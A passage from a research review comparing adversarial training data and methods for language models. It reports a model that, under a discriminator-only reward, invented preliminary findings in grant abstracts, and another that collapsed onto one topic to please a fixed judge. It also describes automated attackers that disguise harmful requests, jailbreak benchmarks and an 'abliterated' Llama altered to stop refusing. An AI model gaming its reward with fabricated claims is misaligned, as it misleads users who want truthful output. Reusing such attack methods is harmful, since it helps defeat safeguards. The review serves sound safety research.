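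DROP, a test that requires reasoning about numbers and dates, was an exception. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on it after training on questions written to fool a model and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones. But DROP's writers had also tried to fool a model, so it is closer to the adversarial tests than to the other 11.

### Why fooling questions can be poor training data

Writers who earn a bonus for fooling a model avoid the kinds of questions it answers well. Kaushik and colleagues compared 1,130 ordinary questions with 1,130 that fooled BERT. They found that 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when" but only 50 of those that fooled BERT did, probably because BERT was good at finding dates. A model trained only on questions that fooled an earlier model sees few of the common, easy questions that fill ordinary tests.

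Wrong answers probably add to the problem. If a writer marks the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly will appear to be fooled, so mistakes are more common among the fooling questions. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions, and discarded a writer's work if at least a fifth of the checked ones were invalid. Of roughly 50,000 questions aimed at BERT, about 13,600 were in the fooling set. If 5% of the 50,000 had wrong answers, and nearly all of those seemed to fool BERT, about 18% of the fooling set would have wrong answers.

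Nie and colleagues had found the opposite, that examples that had fooled a model were much more valuable than the rest of their data. Their comparison differs in two ways that favour these examples. People had checked the labels of these examples but not of the others, and the adversarial test consisted entirely of examples that had fooled a model.

Training data written to fool a stronger model appears to be worse for ordinary use. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had people write questions against three models, in increasing order of strength: BiDAF (which predates BERT), BERT and RoBERTa. They kept only the questions that fooled the model. The next table shows RoBERTa's $F_1$ scores after training on 10,000 questions of each kind. The ordinary questions came from SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and covered the same passages as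 the adversarial ones.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | DROP | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 22.1 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 39.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 41.0 |

The ordinary training set has an advantage on SQuAD because both come from the same source. Natural Questions, whose questions people typed into a search engine, is a fairer test. Training on the data that fooled BiDAF, the weakest adversary, gave the best score there, though the ordinary data's score varied by about three points between runs. Scores on both tests fell as the model used to collect the adversarial training data got stronger. On the hardest test, made of questions written to fool RoBERTa, training on the data that fooled BiDAF worked almost as well as training on the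 data that fooled RoBERTa, the strongest adversary.

Part of the decline may again come from bad questions. Three other people tried to answer each test question. None of them matched the writer's answer on 12% of the questions written to fool BiDAF, 15% of those for BERT and 17% of those for RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues removed these questions from the tests, but did not check the training questions individually. They also suggest that writers trying to fool a stronger model stray further from the questions people normally ask, and that a more capable model might learn more from the hard questions.

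Adding ordinary data removed the loss in this experiment. When Bartolo and colleagues combined the adversarial questions with all 87,599 training questions in SQuAD, RoBERTa's $F_1$ on SQuAD was between 86.5 and 86.7, compared with 86.3 for SQuAD alone. Its score on the questions that fool RoBERTa still rose from 26.7 to as much as 45.9. The ordinary questions served the same purpose as a chat model's retain set. Adversarial questions made up about a tenth of this mixture, compared with a third of Kaushik and colleagues', which may be why mixing worked better here. The tests also differed, since SQuAD supplied most of Bartolo and colleagues' training data but none of Kaushik and colleagues'.

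### When the writers hardly ever succeed

If wrong answers and a skewed choice of topics cause the harm, adversarial writing should do better when a team checks every answer and keeps the questions that fail to fool the model. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) did both in *Models in the Loop*. They randomly assigned workers to conditions, had three other people check every question, and collected 2,000 valid training questions in each condition. The model that workers tried to fool was a version of ELECTRA trained on earlier adversarial questions, and only 1.86% of the new questions fooled it.

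The model trained on adversarial questions nevertheless did better on all 12 of the tests that Kaushik and colleagues used, with an average $F_1$ of 58.8, compared with 52.0 for the model trained on ordinary questions. Gains of 20 points on one test and 15 on DROP account for much of the difference, but the mean gain on the other ten was still 4.7 points. On SQuAD's own test, the model trained on adversarial questions scored 85.0, compared with 85.7 for the other model. Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set reversed that loss and left the model trained on adversarial data four points ahead on the 12 tests.

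Bartolo and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, and models trained on so few examples can vary a good deal. But they tried 20 ways of collecting data, most of which gave the writers a program that suggested questions. The 16 that used an adversary produced averages between 54.5 and 58.8, and the four without one produced averages between 52.0 and 54.3. Chance is unlikely to explain why the two ranges do not overlap.

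The benefit can't have come mainly from the questions that fooled the model, since there were only about 37 of them in 2,000. In one condition without an adversary, writers received suggestions that the model had got wrong, and 4.0% of their finished questions fooled it. That is more than twice the adversarial writers' rate, yet training on their data gave an average of only 54.3. Trying to outwit a model apparently leads people to write more varied or more careful questions. Kaushik and colleagues reached a similar view from their random sample, where the adversarial process seemed to matter more than whether it succeeded. The adversarial writers also took only slightly longer, with a median of 61.5 seconds per question against 57.2 for the ordinary writers.

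### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of data against fixed models, but the argument for adversarial writing depends on repeating the process. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected 20 rounds of language inference data, using only ten passages to keep this feasible. One group of writers worked without a model, another tried to fool the same RoBERTa model throughout, and a third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, and at least three other people labelled each one.

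Three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote the main test, 1,000 examples about the same ten passages, without consulting a model or trying to fool one. The team dropped 21 examples whose labels other people disputed.

Training on ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but that accuracy then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary data, while people scored 93.2%. The third group's dataset was also about 10% smaller, because more of the adversarial examples failed the label check. The model trained on data written against the fixed model had an accuracy between the other two, and the differences between all three were statistically significant.

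The hypotheses may explain this. In the last round, an ordinary writer given a passage about the physicist Michael Faraday wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A writer facing the updated model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles or aunts, which requires counting to check. Hypotheses written against the updated model were longer and more varied, and a model that saw only the hypothesis labelled 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary group. Adversarial writing reduced surface patterns in this experiment, but many remained.

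Wallace and colleagues estimate that each of their adversarial examples cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so datasets of equal size did not have equal budgets. Kiela and colleagues report a similar difference for earlier datasets, with each example costing about $1.00 in Adversarial NLI, compared with $0.50 in SNLI and $0.64 in MNLI. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial data better value over many rounds, because adding more ordinary examples had stopped helping.

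The gain was smaller for ALBERT, a different encoder that had played no part in the collection. It scored 85.8% when trained on data from the updated adversary and 83.1% when trained on ordinary data, so it made 16% fewer errors with the adversarial data.

### How the results fit together

In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, too, ordinary data gave better results after one round, so Kaushik and colleagues may have stopped too early to see a benefit from adversarial data. Updating the model that people were trying to fool also helped, since the same tricks keep working on a model that doesn't change.

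Breadth of topic probably matters more. Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 examples per passage. With that many, writers run out of obvious things to say, and having to fool a model pushes them towards something new. Kaushik and colleagues' training sets had only three or four questions per passage, spread over thousands of passages. Writers still had plenty of obvious questions left to ask, so having to fool a model added less, and the skewed choice of questions that resulted did more harm.

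The tests also differed. Wallace and colleagues' main test covered the same ten passages as the training data, so it measured mastery of a small subject. They also used two inference tests from other sources, one of them a set of MNLI examples from unfamiliar kinds of text. On both, the three final models and the original model all scored about the same. Twenty rounds of adversarial data had neither improved nor damaged this more general ability, whereas Kaushik and colleagues found losses.

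*Models in the Loop* is harder to reconcile with these two studies. It covered many passages in a single round, used very little data and still found a gain on tests from other sources. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adversarial data helps most when there are few examples, whereas Wallace and colleagues found that it helped least in that case. The gain may have come from checking the questions carefully and including some that didn't fool the model, but Kaushik and colleagues' random sample also included such questions and still did slightly worse than ordinary data. To settle the point, one experiment would need to vary the checking, the amount of data and the strength of the adversary separately.

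### Multiplying the questions

People write questions slowly, so Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, trained a language model to generate them. They trained it on the 30,000 training questions from *Beat the AI* and 10,000 from SQuAD to write a question for a given passage and answer, then used it to produce 314,811 new questions.

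Many generated questions did not match their intended answers, so the team had six question-answering models answer each question. They kept the intended answer if at least five of the six models gave it. Otherwise, they used an answer that at least two models gave, and they discarded the question if no two models gave the same answer. This method resembles robust self-training for image classifiers.

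RoBERTa was then trained on the synthetic questions, followed by the human-written ones. Compared with training on the human-written questions alone, it did better on nine of the 12 tests that Kaushik and colleagues had used and slightly worse on the other three. One of the 12, SQuAD, also supplied training data, so it is not a fair out-of-domain test. The model also became more robust. In a randomised trial with new writers, people fooled it on 8.8% of their questions, down from 17.6%.

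The experiment doesn't show how much of that improvement came from the adversarial questions. A control model would need to be trained on the same number of synthetic questions from a generator trained only on ordinary ones. Bartolo and colleagues ran that comparison only on a smaller scale and without the 12 tests. With about 87,600 synthetic questions and no human-written ones, RoBERTa's $F_1$ on SQuAD was 82.6 when the generator was trained on ordinary questions, 80.1 when it was trained on adversarial ones and 84.7 when it was trained on both. The generator trained on both also had the most training data, which may explain some of the higher score.

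Adding 1.5 million synthetic questions about other Wikipedia passages did not make the model more robust. People could then fool it 12.3% of the time, although its average on the six tests that the team summarizes separately rose slightly, from 66.3 to 66.9.

### From small encoders to current models

The question-answering and inference models in all these experiments date from before 2023, and the largest had a few hundred million weights. They learned each task from the examples under study, so a skewed training set left gaps in their abilities. A current language model can already answer questions about a passage, so a few thousand unusual examples would probably do it less harm and might also teach it less. Later work has used the same data to test large models. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, uses the third round of Adversarial NLI. Scores on such a test can't show whether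 training on the data would make a model more or less capable.

People find current models much harder to fool than earlier ones. In Guo and colleagues' test of the adversarially trained GPT-5-Mini, only about one human attack in 250 succeeded. At that rate, collecting many human-written failures would be very expensive, which is one reason developers now have models write many of the hard examples.

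## Experiments with automated adversaries and self-play

A language model can search for another model's failures more cheaply than a person can, and it can keep searching as the other model improves. Researchers have used models as attackers that write prompts meant to draw out unsafe replies, proposers that write problems a solver is likely to get wrong, and judges that look for flaws in an answer. Attackers have made models more robust, but there is little sign that they also make them more capable. Proposers and judges have raised scores in mathematics and other reasoning tasks, but much of that gain seems to come from problems of the right difficulty and more detailed feedback, neither of which requires an adversary.

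### How attackers and defenders earn their rewards

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a request, either disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious. As the defender, it replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate classifier then labels the request and the reply as harmful or harmless, and checks whether the reply is a refusal.

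Suppose each part of the reward is worth one point. The defender gains a point for a harmless reply and loses one for a harmful reply. It gains another point for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses a point for doing the opposite. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a bonus for preserving the intent of the original request. A defender that refuses everything scores 2 on harmful requests but 0 on harmless ones, where a helpful answer would score 2. The reward therefore discourages over-refusal, but a clumsy answer scores as much as a good one.

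Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe according to the reward model. Refusals count as safe, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the replies are useful.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Its method, AdvGame, replaces numerical scores with comparisons by a judge model. When the original request is harmful, the judge picks whichever of the defender's two replies better deflects it by offering safe, related information. It also picks whichever of two attacker prompts gets the more compliant reply. When the request is harmless, the defender should comply and the attacker tries to make it deflect.

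AdvGame rewards the attacker for making the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. This goal is deliberately not the exact opposite of the defender's, because an attacker rewarded for every bad reply could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer.

### Two measurements of Self-RedTeam's cost

Liu and colleagues describe the capability loss as minimal. The table shows scores before and after training, in percent. IFEval tests whether replies follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The chat win rate is adjusted for reply length. The attacks are a fixed set of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection.

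| Model | MMLU | IFEval | Chat win rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5 → 65.3 | 63.4 → 54.9 | 21.1 → 21.2 | 86.6 → 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 → 71.9 | 74.3 → 68.4 | 33.4 → 34.9 | 86.4 → 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.9 → 78.9 | 80.4 → 74.3 | 36.9 → 38.1 | 74.2 → 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0 → 67.6 | 77.3 → 69.3 | 24.7 → 21.4 | 67.5 → 21.4 |

"Minimal" fairly describes the MMLU results but not the IFEval scores, which fell by 6 to 8.5 points. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so chance might explain one drop of that size but is unlikely to explain four.

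Paulus and colleagues retested Self-RedTeam alongside their own method. For Qwen2.5-7B they used the weights Liu and colleagues released, and for Llama-3.1-8B they trained a new version with the public code. IFBench is similar to IFEval, BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Arena-Hard is a chat test scored by a language model.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
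|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| BBH | 68.1 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 71.7 | 60.9 | 71.8 |
| IFBench | 29.4 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 13.1 | 32.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |
| WildJailbreak attack success | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Harmless requests styled as attacks, answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |

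The two papers' results on Qwen are more similar than their summaries suggest. Both found no change on MMLU and worse instruction following. The chat win rate changed little, rising by 1.5 points in one and falling by 1.3 in the other. AdvGame's Qwen model lost as much on BBH as Self-RedTeam's, so it did not stay close to the original on every test.

The Llama results conflict. Liu and colleagues found that MMLU scores fell by 0.4 points, while Paulus and colleagues found that they fell by 4.5. The starting model may explain much of the difference. Paulus and colleagues also tested an "abliterated" Llama, a version altered to stop it refusing, which they used as AdvGame's attacker because the standard Llama refuses to write attacks. It scored 65.5 on MMLU and 59.8 on BBH, very close to the retrained Self-RedTeam model's scores. Self-RedTeam needs one model that can both attack and defend,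 so Paulus and colleagues may have started their retraining from the abliterated version. If they did, most of the loss on these benchmarks happened before any adversarial training.

That can't explain the fall in chat quality, because the abliterated model still scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 13.1 for Self-RedTeam. The type of reward is a more likely cause. Paulus and colleagues trained a version of AdvGame with numerical scores and a different learning algorithm, but kept the two models separate. On Llama, this version scored 68.6 on MMLU but fell to 18.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 20.7 on Arena-Hard. On Qwen, they changed only the judge, from comparing replies to scoring them one at a time, and Arena-Hard fell from 61.3 to 56.3. Comparing two answers makes it possible to reward the better one, which isn't possible with Self-RedTeam's harmfulness and refusal labels.

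Retraining someone else's method is also risky. Liu and colleagues report that latent adversarial training left Llama-3.1-8B answering only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues tested the published Llama-3-8B version of that method and got 62.0%. Each team had more reason to tune its own method than its rival's. AdvGame also used far more computing power, with runs of up to 48 hours on 16 processors, compared with about two to four hours on four processors of the same type for Self-RedTeam.

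### What the live attacker contributes

Liu and colleagues ran controls suggesting that the drop in IFEval scores has a cause other than robustness. In one, the defender trained on a fixed set of requests, with no attacker to rewrite them. Another kept the attacker but didn't require the model to write out private reasoning in a set format before answering.

| IFEval score | Original | Fixed requests | Live attacker | Live attacker, no reasoning format |
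|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.4 | 53.6 | 54.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 70.1 |

The models trained on fixed requests lost just as much, so the attacker didn't cause the loss. On Qwen, most of the loss disappeared without the reasoning format. Perhaps learning one rigid format made the models worse at following other formatting instructions. This explanation works less well for Llama, which still lost 7 points.

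Compared with training on fixed requests, training with the attacker improved robustness, lowering the success rate of the WildJailbreak attacks by between 4.5 and 13 points on the four models. It had no consistent effect on chat win rates, which were slightly lower on three models and 2.6 points higher on Qwen2.5-14B. Training on fixed requests is a nearly matched control, although the attacker's rewritten requests added 50% more training examples.

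With the full method, Llama answered 93.6% of harmless requests written to resemble attacks, but without the reasoning format it answered only 52.8%. On Qwen2.5-14B, however, the format cut the chat win rate from 37.7% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a retain set of ordinary conversations written by the original model.

### Why a solver learns from problems it sometimes solves

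A proposer needs a different reward from an attacker. If it earned points whenever the solver failed, its best strategy would be to write impossible problems, from which the solver would learn nothing. The reason lies in how reinforcement learning commonly trains reasoning models. In an algorithm called GRPO, a model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt is scored against the average of the group:

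$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group's average reward is $\mu$, and $\sigma$ measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model solves a problem once in four attempts, so the average reward is $\mu=0.25$. If $\sigma$ is the average distance from the mean, 0.375, the right answer has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.67. Training therefore favours the reasoning that worked. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model uses computing power on the problem without learning from it.

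In *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026), a scoring rule based on this fact chooses the problems. If the model solves a problem $s$ times in $n$ attempts, the problem's "regret" is

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[s\ge 1] - \frac{s}{n}.$$

If the solver ever succeeds on a problem, the problem's regret is 1 minus the solver's success rate. Otherwise it is zero. A problem solved once in four attempts therefore has a regret of 0.75, one solved three times has 0.25, and one solved every time has zero. The solver is rewarded for correct answers, while the rule favors problems with high regret and doesn't use a second model as the proposer.

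### Gains from chosen problems

In R-Zero, a "challenger" model writes questions meant to be hard for a "solver" model, which trains on them. *NanoFlux* (Anantha, Hor and colleagues, 2025) reports that R-Zero gains 6 to 8 points on reasoning tests with no human-written data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses R-Zero as a baseline for Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base and classes it as ungrounded, since the system generates both the questions and the answers. The paper's method, R-Few, uses the same loop but shows the challenger a few human-written examples. It also selects questions of medium difficulty from both the generated and the human-written ones. This selection moves the method away from adversarial question-writing and towards an ordinary curriculum.

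In Anantha and colleagues' own method, one model combines ideas from 5 to 12 existing questions into a new question, then a second model tries to answer it. OpenAI's o3 checks the questions and solutions using web searches and, for mathematics, code. The method keeps questions that the second model gets wrong, plus some that it solves by very different reasoning. After collecting 200 questions in each subject, they fine-tuned Gemma-4B (4 billion parameters) on them and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on the full existing dataset.

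| Test | Gemma-4B | Fine-tuned on the full dataset | Fine-tuned on 200 NanoFlux questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMHard (arithmetic word problems) | 48.1 | 57.4 | 63.3 |
| GenomeBench (gene editing) | 52.8 | 57.6 | 61.3 |
| MultiMedQA (medicine) | 35.6 | 44.7 | 61.2 |

The adversary may explain little of the 16.5-point gain over the full medical dataset. One of the two models writing questions and solutions was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far stronger than Gemma-4B, and o3 is stronger too. Gemma-4B may have learned from the better explanations. To isolate the adversary's effect, one would need 200 questions from the same models with the same checks, kept whether or not the second model got them wrong.

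Making the questions harder mostly didn't help. When Anantha and colleagues combined more source questions into each new one, accuracy on GenomeBench fell from 64.6% with 5 sources to 53.9% with 10. Accuracy on GSMHard also fell, and accuracy on MultiMedQA peaked at 9 sources. If success came from exposing as many weaknesses as possible, more complicated questions should have led to higher accuracy.

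Faro and colleagues provide a much cleaner test. Their problems come from programs that generate endless puzzles and check the answers. Each "level" is a combination of settings. In Countdown, where the task is to reach a target number by arithmetic, one level might supply four numbers between 1 and 10, and another six numbers up to 100. The method keeps a pool of levels and favours those with high regret. It often creates a new level by changing one setting of an existing one, and occasionally tries a random level. The table compares the method's accuracy, averaged over four runs, with that of the best alternative method.

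| Task | Model | Training steps | Best alternative | Frontier Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 44.7 | 50.9 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 33.8 | 39.2 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Qwen3-4B | 200 | 41.1 | 45.2 |
| Decimal arithmetic | Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Dice probabilities | Qwen3-4B-Base | 500 | 33.3 | 71.8 |
| Largest island in a grid | Olmo3-7B | 500 | 52.0 | 73.7 |

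The difference on decimal arithmetic is about as large as the variation between runs, but the differences on the two longer tasks are far too large to be explained that way. The alternatives stopped improving after about 200 steps, while Frontier Learning kept improving. On the dice task, one alternative discarded every problem that the model always or never solved. Faro and colleagues allowed it the same 256,000 attempts in total, but it reached only 25.4%. Discarding useless problems is evidently not enough if the supply of useful ones runs low.

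On the dice task, accuracy depended on how the method chose and created levels. Favouring high-regret levels from a fixed pool gave 31.2% accuracy. Creating new levels by changing settings, without considering regret, gave 47.1%, with large differences between runs. Doing both gave 62.5%, and adding random levels raised accuracy to 71.8%. The model needed new problems slightly beyond what it could reliably solve, and a simple count of its successes was enough to find them.

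These tests used new levels of the same puzzle, so they measure how well the model learned a particular task. A model that has become much better at calculating dice probabilities may be no better at anything else. The method also needs a program that generates problems and checks answers, which doesn't exist for most of what people ask language models to do. A model acting as proposer may be more useful for those tasks.

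### Judges that look for flaws

A judge leaves the problems alone and changes the reward. It therefore falls outside adversarial training in the strict sense, but the judge and the model it grades still compete. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, divide a model's mathematical reasoning into short slices, and a judge marks each slice as sound or unsound. The model's reward is

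$$R = R^m + R^s,$$

where $R^m$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $R^s$ is the share of slices marked sound. A correct answer with eight of ten slices marked sound earns 1.8, and a wrong answer with the same marks earns 0.8. The judge earns one reward for telling the model's slices from those in reference solutions. It earns another, at half the weight, when its marks agree with whether the final answer was correct.

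The method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.0% to 61.3% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 43.7% to 53.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both models had already been trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Control experiments on the Qwen model separate the sources of its gain.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 56.3 | 40.7 |
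| The same, with an off-the-shelf judge | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| With a judge taught to mark slices, then fixed | 58.6 | 42.0 |
| Judge keeps learning, agreement reward only | 59.4 | 42.8 |
| Judge keeps learning, adversarial reward only | 60.2 | 43.3 |
| Judge keeps learning, both rewards | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3 of the 7.3 points gained on AIME 2024, and a fixed judge adds another 2.3. Letting the judge learn alongside the model adds the last 2.7, though part of that comes from the agreement reward, which isn't adversarial. The full method took 19 hours, compared with 16 for ordinary reinforcement learning, so extra computing power probably explains little of the gain. But 2.7 points is less than one problem on so short an exam. The methods rank in the same order on AIME 2025, which makes a real effect more likely. Some of the gain may have come from stronger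 models, since the judge first learned to mark slices from the verdicts of OpenAI's o4-mini.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can replace the answer check altogether. The judge sees a question and an answer and estimates the probability that the answer came from a set of reference answers rather than from the model. That probability is the model's only reward, and the judge trains at the same time to tell the two sources apart. The table gives accuracy on tasks that have an exact check, which the judge could not access.

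| Training | Multiplying four-digit numbers | Writing code for Countdown | Deriving chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with an exact check | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Exact check multiplied by the judge's score | 92.5 | 85.4 | 77.6 |
| Small judge alone | 86.1 | 71.8 | 77.3 |
| Large judge alone | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |

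On the first two tasks, the large judge and the exact check gave results too close to tell apart, and Bou and colleagues trained the judge-only models for longer. The result is still impressive because the model learned to multiply from a judge that had only seen examples of right answers. This is evidence that an adversary can replace an exact check when none is available, but not that it works better than one.

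The chemistry result looks like a gain of about 14 points over the exact check. Bou and colleagues suggest that the judge helps by giving different wrong answers different scores, so the model has something to learn from when every attempt fails. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the exact check by the judge's score also beat the exact check alone, even though it gives every wrong answer zero. Imitating the same reference answers did better on this task than any of the adversarial methods.

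### Collapse, plateaus and false answers

A fixed adversary soon stops being useful because the model trained against it starts to repeat itself. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. When the defender also learned, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write research abstracts that a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, would classify as real. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, the abstracts stayed varied and matched the biomedical subjects of the reference set.

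Adversaries that keep learning also have limits. In the Countdown coding task, models trained with smaller judges levelled off or got worse, while those with the largest judge were still improving late in training, at around 4,000 steps. In NanoFlux, accuracy in medicine fell from 69.0% with 150 questions to 66.4% with 200. Anantha and colleagues suspect that requiring new questions lets in worse ones as the set grows. Most of these runs were short, at 200 to 1,000 steps, so they can't show whether the gains would last through many rounds, which Wallace and colleagues tested with human writers.

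Wrong answers are the more serious danger for a system that writes its own problems. Faro and colleagues avoid them by having a program check every answer, and NanoFlux reduces them by running code and searching the web. R-Zero has no outside check. If its models make the same mistake, the wrong answer can become the training target, and this is more likely with harder questions. Wrong answers were also a problem in questions that people wrote to fool a model.

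A judge that only compares answers with real examples rewards plausible answers, which can be false. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts of grant proposals from their titles alone. Scientists who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side picked the real one as the fake 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. The model had no preliminary findings to draw on, so it made some up to justify the hypotheses in its abstracts. Training improved the model on its objective but would leave a user who wanted a truthful summary worse off.

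### Robustness and ability in the same model

The proposer and judge studies report gains in ability but include no tests against attackers, so they can't show whether the models also became harder to attack. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame measured both ability and robustness. AdvGame's Qwen model improved on both. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 55.5 to 61.3, and the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 69.6% to 8.5%.

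Paulus and colleagues repeated that training with an attacker that learned to produce prompts in the right format but not to make them more effective. The Arena-Hard score was 61.8, slightly higher than with the improving attacker, and the attack success rate was 16.6%, about twice as high. The gain in chat quality therefore didn't depend on the attacker improving, and neither did most of the robustness. The chat gain probably came from training on the judge's preferences between replies. It may also be partly stylistic, since the same model's score fell from 29.9 to 27.6 on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length.

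None of these studies tested whether problems from an adversary improve reasoning more than ordinary problems of equal difficulty. Such a test would train two copies of a model for the same time, with the same answer checks, on problems that each copy solves equally often. One copy's problems would come from a model rewarded for finding its weaknesses, and the other's from an ordinary generator adjusted only for difficulty. Frontier Learning comes closest, but it covers only the training without an adversary. Its large gains make well-chosen difficulty the better explanation for the reasoning gains for now, though an adversary might still find weaknesses that no setting of a puzzle generator would reach. Testing both copies against attacks as well would show whether learning from hard problems makes a model more robust.

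## Comparisons across models, and whether robustness counts as a capability gain

Researchers rarely train the same model with and without an adversary and then measure both its abilities and its resistance to attack. It takes much less compute to compare existing models and check whether the more capable ones are also harder to attack. The result depends on the kind of attack, and these comparisons can't show what adversarial training does to any one model.

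### Which robustness scores rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. Their paper's title, *Safetywashing*, refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and combined them into the single weighted score that captured the most variation among the models, 71%. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each robustness test, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

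| Robustness test | Contents | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI | Examples that people wrote to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks altered to fool BERT and RoBERTa | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar alterations aimed at newer models | 0.46 |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests in templates that people wrote | −0.31 |
| TAP | Harmful requests that a language model reworded | −0.43 |
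| GCG | Harmful requests with an optimised string added | −0.28 |

Pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68, so Adversarial NLI tracks general capability at least as well as a typical capability test. The original tasks behind AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ had a correlation of 0.62, so AdvGLUE's alterations hardly changed what the tasks measured. A developer could therefore report better "robustness" on either Adversarial NLI or AdvGLUE just by training a larger model.

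Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed sets of adversarial examples are more prone to this problem than attacks that search for a model's weaknesses. But their jailbreaks were also fixed sets, prepared against other models. A better explanation may be that models score well on the first three tests by giving right answers, which more capable models do more often, but score well on the jailbreak tests by refusing, which depends on whether the developer trained them to refuse. With 26 models, a correlation of either sign is unlikely to arise by chance only if its size is at least about 0.39, and only one of the three negative correlations is that large. The jailbreak results are therefore better evidence that capability didn't help than that it did harm.

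Image classifiers showed the same split. Accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong, but a correlation of −0.42 with robustness to optimised perturbations. The 63 networks in the second comparison had all undergone adversarial training. Their developers may have trained them against perturbations of different sizes, which would produce a negative correlation because training against larger perturbations tends to raise robustness and lower accuracy on unaltered images.

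### Results from newer models

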